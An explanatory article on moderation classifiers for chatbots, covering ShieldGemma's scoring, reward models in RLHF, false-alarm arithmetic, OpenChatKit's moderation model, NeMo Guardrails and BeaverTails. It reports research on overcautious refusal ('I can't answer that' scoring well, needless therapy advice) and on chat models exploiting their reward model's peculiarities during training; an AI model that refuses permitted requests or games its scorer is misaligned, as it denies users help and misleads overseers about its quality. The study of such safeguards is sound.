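# Moderation classifiers that score chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness

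## What a moderation classifier does and how it is joined to a chat model

A moderation classifier is a model that scores the text going into or out of a chatbot, usually for harm. It is separate from the chat model, which is a language model fine-tuned for conversation and writes the answers. Companies and researchers also call these classifiers guard models, guardrails or safeguards. Developers use them to reject requests, withhold answers and, during training, steer a chat model towards better answers. Some of these classifiers rate how helpful an answer is or detect whether it is a refusal. Much of the work since 2022 is about whether two scores, one for harm and one for helpfulness, can make a chat model safer without making it less useful.

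*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines the task, in its simplest form, as a function $f_p(x)$, which equals 1 if the content $x$ is harmful under the policy $p$ and 0 otherwise. A safety policy is a set of written rules about what is allowed, and the same sentence can break one policy and satisfy another. "I will kill you" counts as violence under OpenAI's categories (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022), but in a novel it may bother nobody.

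The input $x$ can be the user's prompt, the chat model's answer, or both. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), a set of classifiers built on the company's Gemma 2 language models, uses different instructions for the two cases. A prompt must neither contain harmful content nor try to elicit it. An answer must not contain it, and the classifier gets the prompt only as context. The context matters because an answer such as "about two spoonfuls" is neither harmful nor harmless until one knows the question. (BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers, takes this further and labels the pair as a unit.)

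The classifier can output a yes-or-no label, a harm category or a number. OpenAI's moderation service returns all three: an overall flag and, for each of 13 categories, a true-or-false value and a score between 0 and 1.

### Harmlessness and helpfulness

Suppose a user writes: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" Four answers cover the combinations.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless |
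|---|---|---|
| "Keep a log for a week, show it to your neighbour, and take it to the council if nothing changes." | yes | yes |
| "Put a sleeping pill in a sausage and throw it over the fence." | yes | no |
| "I can't help with that." | no | yes |
| "People who keep dogs like that deserve a beating." | no | no |

Helpfulness here does not include safety, so the drugged-sausage answer counts as helpful because it does what the prompt asks. The refusal contains nothing that any harm category forbids, so it counts as harmless, but it does not help the user. A classifier that scores only harm therefore rates the refusal as highly as the advice about the log.

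This is a practical problem for anyone who trains on such a score. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They observe that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on hostile prompts, and that learning to recognise a harmful request and give this reply is easier than learning to be useful. Some of their early chat models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Scorers they trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so the two judgements often conflicted on their data.

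When the only way to do what the prompt asks is harmful, a refusal can still help the user by explaining the problem and trying to talk them out of it. Bai and colleagues call a chat model that does this a "hostage negotiator" and say their data collection made the skill very hard to learn.

### How a language model yields a score

Many moderation classifiers are themselves language models. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. To get a harm score out of this, the developer asks a question whose answer has to begin with "Yes" or "No". The *ShieldGemma* instruction presents the text, then one rule (against hate speech, say), then asks whether the text violates the rule. The score compares the logits $z$ of the two possible first words:

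$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logits are 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No", the score is $e^{2.0} / (e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}) \approx 7.39 / 9.04$, or about 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. The formula in *ShieldGemma* adds a temperature $T$, which divides both logits before the exponential (with $T = 2$ the example score falls to 0.68), and a constant $\alpha$, which pulls every score towards one half. Google set $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$ for the published results, which gives the plain formula.

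Getting a score takes little compute because the model processes the text once and generates none of its own. But each instruction contains only one rule, so checking for six types of harm takes six passes. Google uses the highest of the six scores as the overall score.

A score is more useful than a label because the application can choose its own threshold, the value above which it treats a text as harmful. The example, which scored 0.82, counts as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. This score may not be a probability in the everyday sense. It is the weight the model puts on one word over another, and only a test on labelled data can show whether 82% of texts with that score are harmful.

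### Training on labels and training on pairs

The classifier learns from individual labelled texts. For *ShieldGemma*, three people rated each text and the majority rating became its label; 10,500 of these texts were used for training. Training usually minimizes a loss of $-\log s$ for a text labelled harmful and $-\log(1-s)$ for one labelled harmless, where $s$ is the classifier's score. A score of 0.82 gives a loss of about 0.2 if the text is labelled harmful and about 1.7 if it is labelled harmless.

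A reward model learns from pairs. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and the model gives each answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$. Bai and colleagues, who say "preference model", relate the difference between two numbers to the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. That gives the pairwise loss, where $y_w$ is the answer they chose, $y_l$ the one they passed over, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$:

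$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The arithmetic for two answers is the same as for the two words. If the chosen answer scores 1.5 higher than the other, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If it scores 1.5 lower, the loss is 1.70.

What differs is the meaning of the number. Add 100 to every reward and the loss does not change, so a reward of 3 on its own means nothing, and there is no natural place to put a threshold. A label can record that both answers are harmful, whereas a pair records only which is worse. (The cost models of Safe RLHF, a later training method, get round this by making zero the border between safe and unsafe.)

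Pairs also have the advantage that people can compare two answers without the detailed rules that labels need. Markov and colleagues found that when labelling instructions were imprecise, annotators relied on their own judgement and produced inconsistent data that hindered the model's training. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, also found that training a model on ranked answers worked much better than training it to imitate good ones, while training it to sort good answers from bad worked about as well as imitation.

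### Ways of joining a scorer to a chat model

The simplest arrangement is to have the classifier score the prompt and block it if the score is too high. The user has to wait for the classifier to read the prompt before the first word of the answer appears. Blocking a prompt saves computation because the chat model never runs. But the score is based on the prompt alone, so the classifier can block a harmful-looking prompt that a chat model with some safety training might have handled well. It can also let through an innocent-looking prompt that someone has crafted to extract a harmful answer.

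Checking the answer instead lets the classifier judge what the chat model actually wrote. Users notice the delay, because chatbots normally show words as they are generated, and an application that checks the whole answer has to hold it back until it is complete. Blocking an answer also wastes the computation used to produce it, and a false alarm means that the user loses a good answer. Developers can check both the input and the output. GitLab's *Add output moderation to OpenAI::Client*, a proposed change to the software company's code, has settings for checking the input, the output, both or neither, and raises an error when a text violates OpenAI's content policy.

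A larger classifier makes the user wait longer at both checks. On Google's own test set of answers, the *ShieldGemma* model with 2 billion parameters scored almost as well as the one with 27 billion, with an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.743 compared with 0.758.

An application can also respond to a bad score by drawing another answer, which is called rejection sampling. If the classifier rejects a share $q$ of the answers to some prompt, and the draws are independent, the average number of draws is $1/(1-q)$. With $q = 0.2$ that is 1.25. With $q = 0.95$ it is 20, so the application needs a limit on draws and a fallback. Fewer good answers are lost this way, since a false alarm usually leads only to a second draw, unless the classifier reacts to the topic itself and rejects every answer. Bai and colleagues use the term for a variant that takes more computation, in which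 the chat model writes several answers, most often 16, and a reward model picks the best. Their crowdworkers found these chat models slower to work with, and Anthropic raised the workers' pay to compensate.

All of this happens while somebody waits. The scorer can instead do its work in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the chat model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Bai and colleagues used

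$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}} D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the chat model has drifted from its starting point; they set $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ to only 0.001. The cost is a large amount of computation up front (they had about 506,000 prompts to train on) and no delay afterwards. The lost answers are harder to see. No log records them, because the chat model has simply learned to refuse.

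Training can also lead a chat model to exploit its scorer's mistakes. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained chat models against one reward model while checking them with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the chat model was exploiting peculiarities of its scorer. The check can understate the problem because the two reward models may share faults. Safe RLHF and Meta's Llama 2-Chat use separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores in training.

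Finally, a developer can run the classifier over training data before training starts and remove or label what it flags. The classifier reads each example only once and users don't notice the filtering, but the classifier's errors affect what the chat model is trained on. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. A filter with that fault would remove ordinary text about black women from the data. A less drastic option is to use the scores to choose which texts people review. Markov and colleagues chose texts for human labelling partly by high or uncertain scores, and found up to 22 times as many examples of rare kinds of harmful text.

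*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a less standard arrangement, which uses OpenAI's moderation score to steer an answer as the chat model produces it. The method makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the chat model, generates an answer for each change, and adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the harm score. On five chat models, this removed nearly every flagged answer, typically within two steps, though each step requires generating several complete answers. The classifier that guided the search also judged its success, so the result shows that the method can lower this particular score, but is weaker evidence that people would find the answers less harmful.

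### Why rare harm makes false alarms common

How many good answers a classifier wrongly flags depends heavily on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose a chat model writes 1,000,000 answers, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers (its recall) and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

The classifier catches 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful answers, but it also flags 19,900 (2%) of the 995,000 harmless ones. Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flagged answers are harmful, so the precision is about 18%. An application that blocks everything flagged therefore blocks more than four harmless answers for every harmful one.

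Accuracy is a misleading measure of this classifier. The classifier is right about 98% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators, and switched to F1 on selected samples for each category.

Harmful content can be much rarer than 0.5% in real use. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At 0.04%, the same classifier would have a precision of under 2%. Test sets contain far more harmful text. About two in five of the texts in the *ShieldGemma* test data are harmful, and on that mixture the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 97%. A developer can therefore learn little about the share of false alarms in real use from a good precision or F1 on a benchmark, unless the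 benchmark also gives the false positive rate.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful content through. If the false positive rate fell to 0.2% with recall unchanged, precision would rise to 69%, but raising the threshold alone rarely achieves this without lowering recall.

### From comment sections to chatbots

Scoring text for harm is older than chatbots. In 2017 Google released the Perspective API, which any website could use to score comments, and by 2021 it handled about 500 million requests a day, according to the news site OODA Loop. Jigsaw's *Research* page credits the API to Jigsaw, a Google unit, and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. The API scores toxicity, which *3D4ALL* (2021), a paper on moderating three-dimensional content, defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, and its model learned from people's ratings of internet comments.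 Rudeness is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, because a polite answer can still explain how to commit a crime. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

OpenAI made its moderation endpoint, which Markov and colleagues describe, for language models. Their classifier predicted eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus three severe subcategories. It had its own output layer for the categories instead of using the yes-and-no method. OpenAI offered it free to its developers to check text from its own models. A 2024 version improved accuracy across forty languages, according to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*. The current version also takes images and has a category for advice on illicit acts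 such as shoplifting, but none of the categories concerns helpfulness.

Anthropic's 2022 preference data covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to chat models and choose between two answers at each turn. In one task the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, and in the other they tried to provoke harm and picked the more harmful one. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic did not define either term for the workers, and its researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

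In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) count more than 200 models trained on the data. They also read about 4,200 of the conversations that the data treat as the harmless choice. In 11.8% of these, the chat model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers did the labelling themselves, and others might label some conversations differently, but the percentages are far too large to be explained by such differences. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to prefer the less harmful answer, which is quite often one where the chat model failed to respond properly.

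According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), developers have had a second way to get its moderation scores since 4 June 2026. They can ask for the scores in the same request that generates an answer, and they get one result for the prompt and another for the answer. The chat model writes its answer as usual, and nothing is blocked automatically. OpenAI tells developers to check the scores before showing the answer to anyone, and to treat them as signals rather than "an automatic blocking decision". A refusal that discusses harmful content can itself be flagged. If the application streams the answer word by word, the scores arrive only at the end, when the user may already have read it.

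Developers in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, disagreed about the value of this option. One objected that the chat model has already received the prompt by the time the score comes back, so the option doesn't help applications whose users submit forbidden material. Another liked that it saves a separate call when one model's output feeds the next. A reply, apparently from OpenAI, recommended the standalone endpoint for anyone who wants to screen prompts first. Application developers choose the threshold and decide whether to block, generate another answer or refer the case to a person. OpenAI warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the model that produces them.

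## OpenChatKit, a chat model published with its own moderation model

On 10 March 2023 Together, a company that rents out computing for AI, released OpenChatKit, a set of models and tools for building chatbots. It included a moderation classifier that anyone could download and change. Developers can query OpenAI's moderation classifier but cannot retrain it, because it runs on OpenAI's servers. Together prepared the training data for its release with LAION, a volunteer community that makes open datasets, and Ontocord, a company that works on AI compliance.

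Together's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023) describes two models. The chat model, GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B, has 20 billion parameters. Together made it by fine-tuning GPT-NeoX, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, on 43 million instructions. The moderation model, GPT-JT-Moderation-6B, has 6 billion parameters. Together based it on GPT-JT, a model it had built a few months earlier. Together reported that GPT-JT came close to much larger models at classifying text. The kit also has recipes for fine-tuning the chat model and a retrieval system that looks up text, for example in Wikipedia, before the chat model answers. Together released the weights of both models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

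The moderation model has six billion parameters, which is a lot for a classifier that accompanies a chat model of 20 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the classifier needs about 12 GB of memory on top of the chat model's 40 GB.

### One message through the system

Suppose a user writes, "I hate my job and I don't want to go there." The application gives the moderation model a prompt that lists the five possible labels, then a few correctly labeled messages, and finally the user's message. The model continues the text by writing a label for that message. Including labeled examples in the prompt this way is called few-shot classification.

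Together's model card, *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, contains an example of such a prompt, in which the message about the job has the label "possibly needs caution". The application then checks whether the chat model may reply. The table gives Together's rule for each label and an example from the card.

| Label | Example | Reply allowed |
|---|---|---|
| casual | "I want to call in sick" | yes |
| possibly needs caution | "I hate my job and I don't want to go there." | yes |
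| probably needs caution | (none) | yes |
| needs caution | "Something tells me that you're sitting in the wrong section of the Stormfront bus." | yes |
| needs intervention | "... so we should do something about these people." | no |

So the user gets an answer about the job. Only the label "needs intervention" blocks a reply, and the user then sees a notice that the chatbot could not answer the request.

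By default, the three labels that mention caution have no effect, and the chat model answers as it would a casual message. Even the remark about Stormfront, a white supremacist website, gets a normal reply. A developer could use these labels to show a helpline number or send the conversation to a person, or could also block messages labelled "needs caution". Together chose the most permissive of the four possible thresholds between the five ordered labels.

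The moderation model outputs a label but no score, which makes the threshold hard to adjust finely. *ShieldGemma* gets its score by comparing the logits of "Yes" and "No" as the first word. Comparing first words doesn't work here because "needs caution" and "needs intervention" start with the same word, and the choice between these labels determines whether the user gets an answer. A developer who wanted a score would have to compare the second words.

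### What the labels measure

Together does not define the labels in the announcement or on the model card. Judging by their names and the examples, they indicate how much caution a message calls for. But the scale mixes how certain one can be that a message is a problem ("possibly", "probably") with how strong the response should be ("caution", "intervention"), so a message that is probably harmless but would be very serious if it weren't has no obvious place on it.

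Some of the examples also depend on context. The message that needs intervention complains that certain people are doing terrible things and getting away with it. After a remark about Stormfront, the complaint sounds like a threat, but the same words could come from someone who wants to report a fraud.

Together's model labels messages with five levels of caution, which do not record the kind of harm involved. Nguyen, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *The OIG Dataset*, wanted each chatbot provider to set its own rules, for example by allowing sexual content but prohibiting attempts to extract personal information. Their moderation dataset was meant to have labels such as "hate" and "sexual content" for this purpose. A provider with those rules could not use Together's model to separate the two kinds of message.

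Nothing in OpenChatKit scores helpfulness. If the moderation model is given only the question, it can't distinguish between answers. The question about the neighbour's barking dog gets the same label whether the answer is the advice to keep a log, the drugged sausage, the refusal or the insult. If the model is also given the answer, it might flag the one about the drugged sausage, but it has no label for an answer that is harmless but useless.

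### Training data and settings

Together trained the moderation model on version 0.1 of OIG-moderation, a dataset that Ontocord released with the kit. Its main source is ProsocialDialog, a dataset of conversations from the Allen Institute for AI. To provide more casual messages, Together added a small number of ordinary queries from OIG, the much larger dataset used to train the chat model. This addition was probably important, because a classifier trained on little harmless text is likely to raise false alarms, but Together does not report how many queries it added.

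Nguyen and colleagues describe a much broader OIG-moderation dataset than Together's model card does. Theirs includes Anthropic's red-team conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, along with toxic website comments rewritten as instructions, sexual prompts from LAION's community and synthetic messages about depression. The model card mentions none of these. Their description apparently fits version 0.2, which has about 134,000 examples, compared with 66,000 in version 0.1, according to LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist*.

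The examples on the card are conversational remarks, and none is a request for instructions, so they don't show whether the model recognises a polite request for help with a crime.

Together trained the model on eight A100 graphics processors with the AdamW optimizer, processing 64 examples per step. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, rose to 0.00001 over the first 100 steps, then stayed constant. One pass through the 66,000 examples takes about 1,030 steps, but the card does not give the number of passes.

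### Whether the model checks answers

Together wrote in its announcement that the moderation model checks "the user utterance" and filters which questions the chatbot responds to, but wrote on the model card that it checks "both the user question and the bot answer". The model could catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question only if it checks the answer too.

The example prompt on the card fits the announcement better. It takes one message at a time, and all five messages read like something a user would write. A developer could put the chat model's answer there instead, but the moderation model would then classify it without the question.

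The documentation for the code does not show either check in operation. Together's *OpenChatKit*, the guide in the code repository, covers training the chat model, running it and adding retrieval. It includes a command-line program for talking to the chat model. *OpenChatKit Inference* lists ten options for this program, such as answer length and retrieval, but none turns on moderation. A later edition of the guide adds a smaller chat model and still has no instructions for moderation. Unless the program has an undocumented check, a developer who followed the instructions got a chat model with no moderation and had to write the code to connect it to the moderation model.

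Together also ran a public demo, which may have used one or both checks. The copy on Hugging Face's *OpenChatKit* page consists of a tiny web page, a stylesheet and a short description, so the models presumably ran on Together's own servers, where outsiders could not see how they were connected.

### No accuracy figures

Together published no accuracy figures for the moderation model. The announcement includes benchmark results only for the chat model. The model card includes a warning that the classifier may produce false positives and false negatives, but no estimate of how often.

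The change history in Together's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B* (2023) shows that an automated account proposed adding evaluation results to the model card in November 2023. These were probably not moderation results, because the same account's proposal for a related model, shown in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, contains scores from a general leaderboard for language models.

A developer needs the recall and the false positive rate for "needs intervention" alone. A single accuracy figure for all five labels would not have helped much, because it also counts errors that don't affect whether the user gets an answer, such as confusing "casual" with "needs caution".

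### A test of prompt checks and answer checks

Later in 2023, researchers at the chip maker Nvidia published *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for controlling chatbots and measures what checks on prompts and answers add to a chat model. The toolkit's checks use a general language model rather than a specially trained classifier like Together's. The first checks whether a prompt would make a chatbot break moderation policies. The second checks whether the answer is legal, ethical and harmless, without seeing the prompt.

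The test used 200 prompts. Half came from Anthropic's red-team data, sampled from the prompts that people had rated most successful at provoking bad answers. The other half were genuine requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Prompts that passed the first check went to the chat model, and its answers then went through the second check. The researchers tried this with two OpenAI models. A refusal by the chat model itself counts as blocking, so the rows without checks are not zero for harmful prompts.

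| Chat model | Checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | none | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | prompt | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | prompt and answer | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | none | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | prompt and answer | about 99% | 2% |

Rebedea and colleagues conclude that the two checks together are more robust than either one alone. They give no figures for the answer check alone, so readers can compare the pair only with the other check. For text-davinci-003, adding the answer check reduced the number of harmful prompts that got through from 13 to 3, but it also blocked two more helpful requests.

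The results for text-davinci-003 also suggest that a model can recognise harmful requests even if it would answer them. Without the toolkit's checks, it answered 76 of the 100 harmful prompts. In the toolkit's sample code, the same model appears to both write the answers and perform the checks. If the test worked this way, the model recognised most of these prompts as harmful when asked directly.

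Both models are long out of date, but the figures for gpt-3.5-turbo show how much the benefit of the checks depends on the chat model. It already refused 93% of the harmful prompts, so the checks could add only about six percentage points, and they blocked 2% of the helpful requests. That trade-off looks good when half the prompts are harmful. If only 5,000 of 1,000,000 prompts were harmful, the same share as in the earlier example about answers, the checks would block about 300 more harmful prompts and 19,900 harmless ones, or about 66 harmless prompts for each additional harmful one.

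This estimate is rough because the 2% comes from two requests out of 100, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. But even at 0.2%, the checks would block six or seven harmless prompts for each additional harmful one. The test also had no harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, the kind a check is most likely to block by mistake.

### Retraining and later use

Together calls its moderation model a baseline and expects developers to adapt it. In the announcement, it advises anyone who fine-tunes the chat model for a new purpose to consider which questions the moderation model may need to filter and, "if necessary", to prepare new data and fine-tune that model too. For example, a bank might want its support chatbot to turn away questions about football. These are harmless, so the moderation model would have to learn to recognize off-topic questions. The repository's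 guide has a script for fine-tuning the chat model but doesn't mention one for the moderation model.

There is little evidence of later use. Nguyen and colleagues list six other safety models that LAION volunteers had trained on parts of the moderation data, which they describe as still in development. This shows that people used the dataset, but doesn't establish that anyone used Together's classifier. A copy of Together's model card, *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, lists 1,095 downloads in one month, which is evidence of interest but not that any chatbot depended on the model.

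Together last edited the card on 15 March, five days after the announcement, although the change history runs to November 2023. Together also offered the classifier as a hosted service, which it retired on 22 August 2024, according to the entry *GPT-JT Moderation 6B* in LLM Reference, an independent catalogue of models.

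## BeaverTails, judging the answer together with the question

Together's example prompt gives the moderation model the user's message but not the reply. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues at Peking University (2023) argued that filters of this kind deny people answers that would have been safe. They proposed scoring the prompt and the answer as a pair, and published a large dataset for training classifiers to do it.

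In one prompt in the BeaverTails paper, a child seems to be asking why a teacher touches them under their clothes and tells them to keep it secret. A filter for sexual content involving children would probably block this message. The child would get no reply, although the right answer (that this is wrong and the child should tell an adult they trust) is safe.

A question-answer pair counts as harmless if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 BeaverTails harm categories, meaning it neither encourages harm nor leads to it. A pair with a dangerous question can still be harmless if the answer removes the danger. Ji and colleagues call this approach QA moderation. The table compares it with a filter that checks only the prompt.

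| Prompt | Answer | Prompt filter | Label for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" | "Keep a log and take it to the council." | allows | safe |
| "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How do I make it stop?" | "Put a sleeping pill in a sausage." | allows | unsafe |
| "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | "Don't. It's cruel and illegal. If the barking is the trouble, go to the council." | blocks | safe |
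| "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | "Hide the poison in some meat." | blocks | unsafe |

A filter that checks only the prompt lets through the answer about the drugged sausage and blocks the good reply to the user who wants to poison a dog. Scoring the question and answer together avoids both mistakes, but the chat model then has to run on every prompt. The combined label also doesn't show what the user wanted, so a developer who wants to know which users ask about poisoning dogs still needs a separate score for the prompt.

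### What the dataset contains

The group collected more than 28,000 prompts, mainly from Anthropic's red-team conversations, keeping only the first question from each. It then had Alpaca-7B, a chat model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's LLaMA, write several answers to each prompt it used. The group set the temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely and the answers more varied. The answers average 61 words.

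The paper reports 333,963 labelled pairs in the larger of the two releases, counting each pair once for every label it received. The release has 99,734 distinct pairs, built from 16,851 prompts, and on average more than three people labelled each one. Of the labels, 55.36% are "unsafe". The smaller release has 30,207 pairs with one label each.

The 14 categories are hate speech; discrimination; violence and incitement; theft and financial crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. The annotators' instructions include rulings on borderline cases. If an answer gets the events of 6 January 2021 completely wrong, the pair still counts as safe, because the error doesn't concern personal safety,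 law or morality. Answering a question about drink-driving with "It's illegal, but please drive slowly when you do" counts as unsafe. An answer that agrees with an antisemitic remark is also unsafe, because it contains no rebuttal.

Annotators also ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which gave 361,903 comparisons of each kind. For helpfulness, they had instructions to disregard law and morality and consider only whether an answer accomplishes the task. For harmlessness, every safe answer ranks above every unsafe one. Among safe answers, one that offers advice, facts or legal background ranks above a bare refusal.

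Because of this preference for advice, the harmlessness ranking puts the suggestion to keep a log above "I can't help with that", whereas both would get the same plain harm score. This treats one kind of helpfulness as part of harmlessness, so the two rankings are less independent than Ji and colleagues suggest. The helpfulness ranking can place a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one, because annotators had to ignore whether an answer was correct and, when two answers seemed equally helpful, prefer the more persuasive and specific one.

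### Why the group changed its annotation process

AIJet Data, an annotation company, chose 70 workers from about 200 candidates. Each had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. For the first two weeks, the workers labelled the safety of each question-answer pair and ranked the answers in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch.

The workers and the researchers disagreed about what makes an answer harmless when the prompt is harmful. They differed over whether an incorrect answer is also harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. These disagreements also ruined much of the ranking data, because safe answers must rank above unsafe ones and a wrong safety label therefore puts an answer in the wrong part of the order.

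The group then split the work into two stages. In the first, a worker decides whether the pair poses a risk in each of the 14 categories. The pair is labeled safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. In the second, a worker sees several answers to one prompt, already labeled for safety, and ranks them for helpfulness and for harmlessness. A worker who thinks a label is wrong can flag it, and the researchers then check the comparisons that involve that answer.

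According to Ji and colleagues, the change raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Over two months, agreement between the workers and the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the items they sampled from it. The new process probably explains much of the improvement, since 14 narrow questions leave less to interpret than one broad question. But the two teams also discussed questions raised by the workers almost daily, and nobody tested the old process with workers who had as much practice.

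### What the agreement rates imply

The workers agreed with one another on 81.68% of safety labels, 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time on each. Agreement on the comparisons was close to the 63% for Anthropic's data, even though the Peking group wrote pages of definitions and Anthropic did not.

A simple calculation shows what this means for a classifier. Suppose that each label has a correct value and each worker independently gets a share $e$ of them wrong. Two workers then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

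$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

For the safety label, setting this to 0.8168 gives $e \approx 0.10$. A perfect classifier would match one worker's label only about 90% of the time, so a developer who tested it against single labels would mistake the workers' errors for the classifier's. A majority vote among three workers would be wrong only about 3% of the time, so the larger release is better for testing.

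For the comparisons, $e$ is about 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.27 for harmlessness, so roughly one comparison in four has the two answers in the wrong order. The yes-or-no safety label is by far the most reliable part of the data.

These estimates are rough because workers who follow the same instructions may make the same mistakes, and a model can learn them. A cost model that the group trained for Safe RLHF matched 95.6% of held-out safety labels in the smaller release, which is above the estimated maximum.

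### Beaver-Dam-7B and its test

The group trained a classifier, Beaver-Dam-7B, on the safety labels. PKU-Alignment's *BeaverDam Model Card* describes it as a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that checks a prompt and its answer for harm in the 14 categories. The classifier does not score helpfulness.

To test it, the group gave 140 red-team prompts, ten for each category, to four chat models: Alpaca-7B, the larger Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-7B (another model built from LLaMA) and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Beaver-Dam-7B, GPT-4 and members of the annotation team each labelled the question-answer pairs. The group prompted GPT-4 with the names of the 14 categories and asked it to write "flagged" or "unflagged", followed by an explanation.

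The three judges usually agreed, and GPT-4 matched the human labels more often than Beaver-Dam-7B did. All three rated the two Alpaca models the least safe, and Vicuna-7B about as safe as gpt-3.5-turbo. They disagreed more about the Alpaca answers than about the others. Ji and colleagues infer that the judges tend to agree on safe pairs and differ slightly on unsafe ones.

Chance could explain part of that pattern. Two judges who each flag 5% of pairs at random will agree on about 90% of them, while two who each flag half at random will agree on 50%. Agreement therefore tends to be higher for a chat model that rarely gives unsafe answers, even if the judges are no better at recognising unsafe answers.

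The test also used only 140 pairs, so an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The human judges came from the team whose labels had trained the classifier, so their agreement with it shows that Beaver-Dam-7B had learned that team's rules. People with other rules might agree with it less. All the prompts were provocative, so the test doesn't measure the false positive rate for ordinary conversation.

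Ji and colleagues ran the same pairs through the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, joining each prompt and answer into one text. Perspective gave low scores to many answers about terrorism, drugs and animal abuse that all three judges had flagged. It also reacted to explicit words in the prompt even when the answer was harmless, and it gave longer texts lower scores.

OpenAI's classifier took context into account better but flagged none of the Alpaca pairs about terrorism, privacy or drugs, although the judges unanimously flagged at least half of them. This is mostly because OpenAI's service had no categories for these subjects at the time. In the sexual content category, it flagged one of the ten gpt-3.5-turbo pairs and two of the ten Vicuna-7B pairs, all of which the judges considered safe.

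### Drawing again until the pair is safe

In 2023, Ji and colleagues proposed using the classifier for "multi-round rejection sampling", in which the application generates new answers until one passes. They presented this as the main benefit of scoring the question and answer together, because the user gets a safe answer instead of a refusal, but they did not test it.

Suppose 40% of a chat model's answers to some prompt are unsafe, and the classifier misses 10% of unsafe answers and rejects 5% of safe ones. Of 100 draws, the classifier accepts 4 of the 40 unsafe answers and 57 of the 60 safe ones. It accepts 61% of draws, and $4/61$, or about 6.6%, of those are unsafe. The application needs an average of 1.6 draws to get an accepted answer.

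The 6.6% stays the same no matter how many times the application draws a new answer, because every answer comes from the same chat model and goes through the same classifier. An answer accepted on the fifth draw is as likely to be unsafe as one accepted on the first. Only a better classifier or a safer chat model can lower the 6.6%. The table shows what happens if 1,000 people send this prompt.

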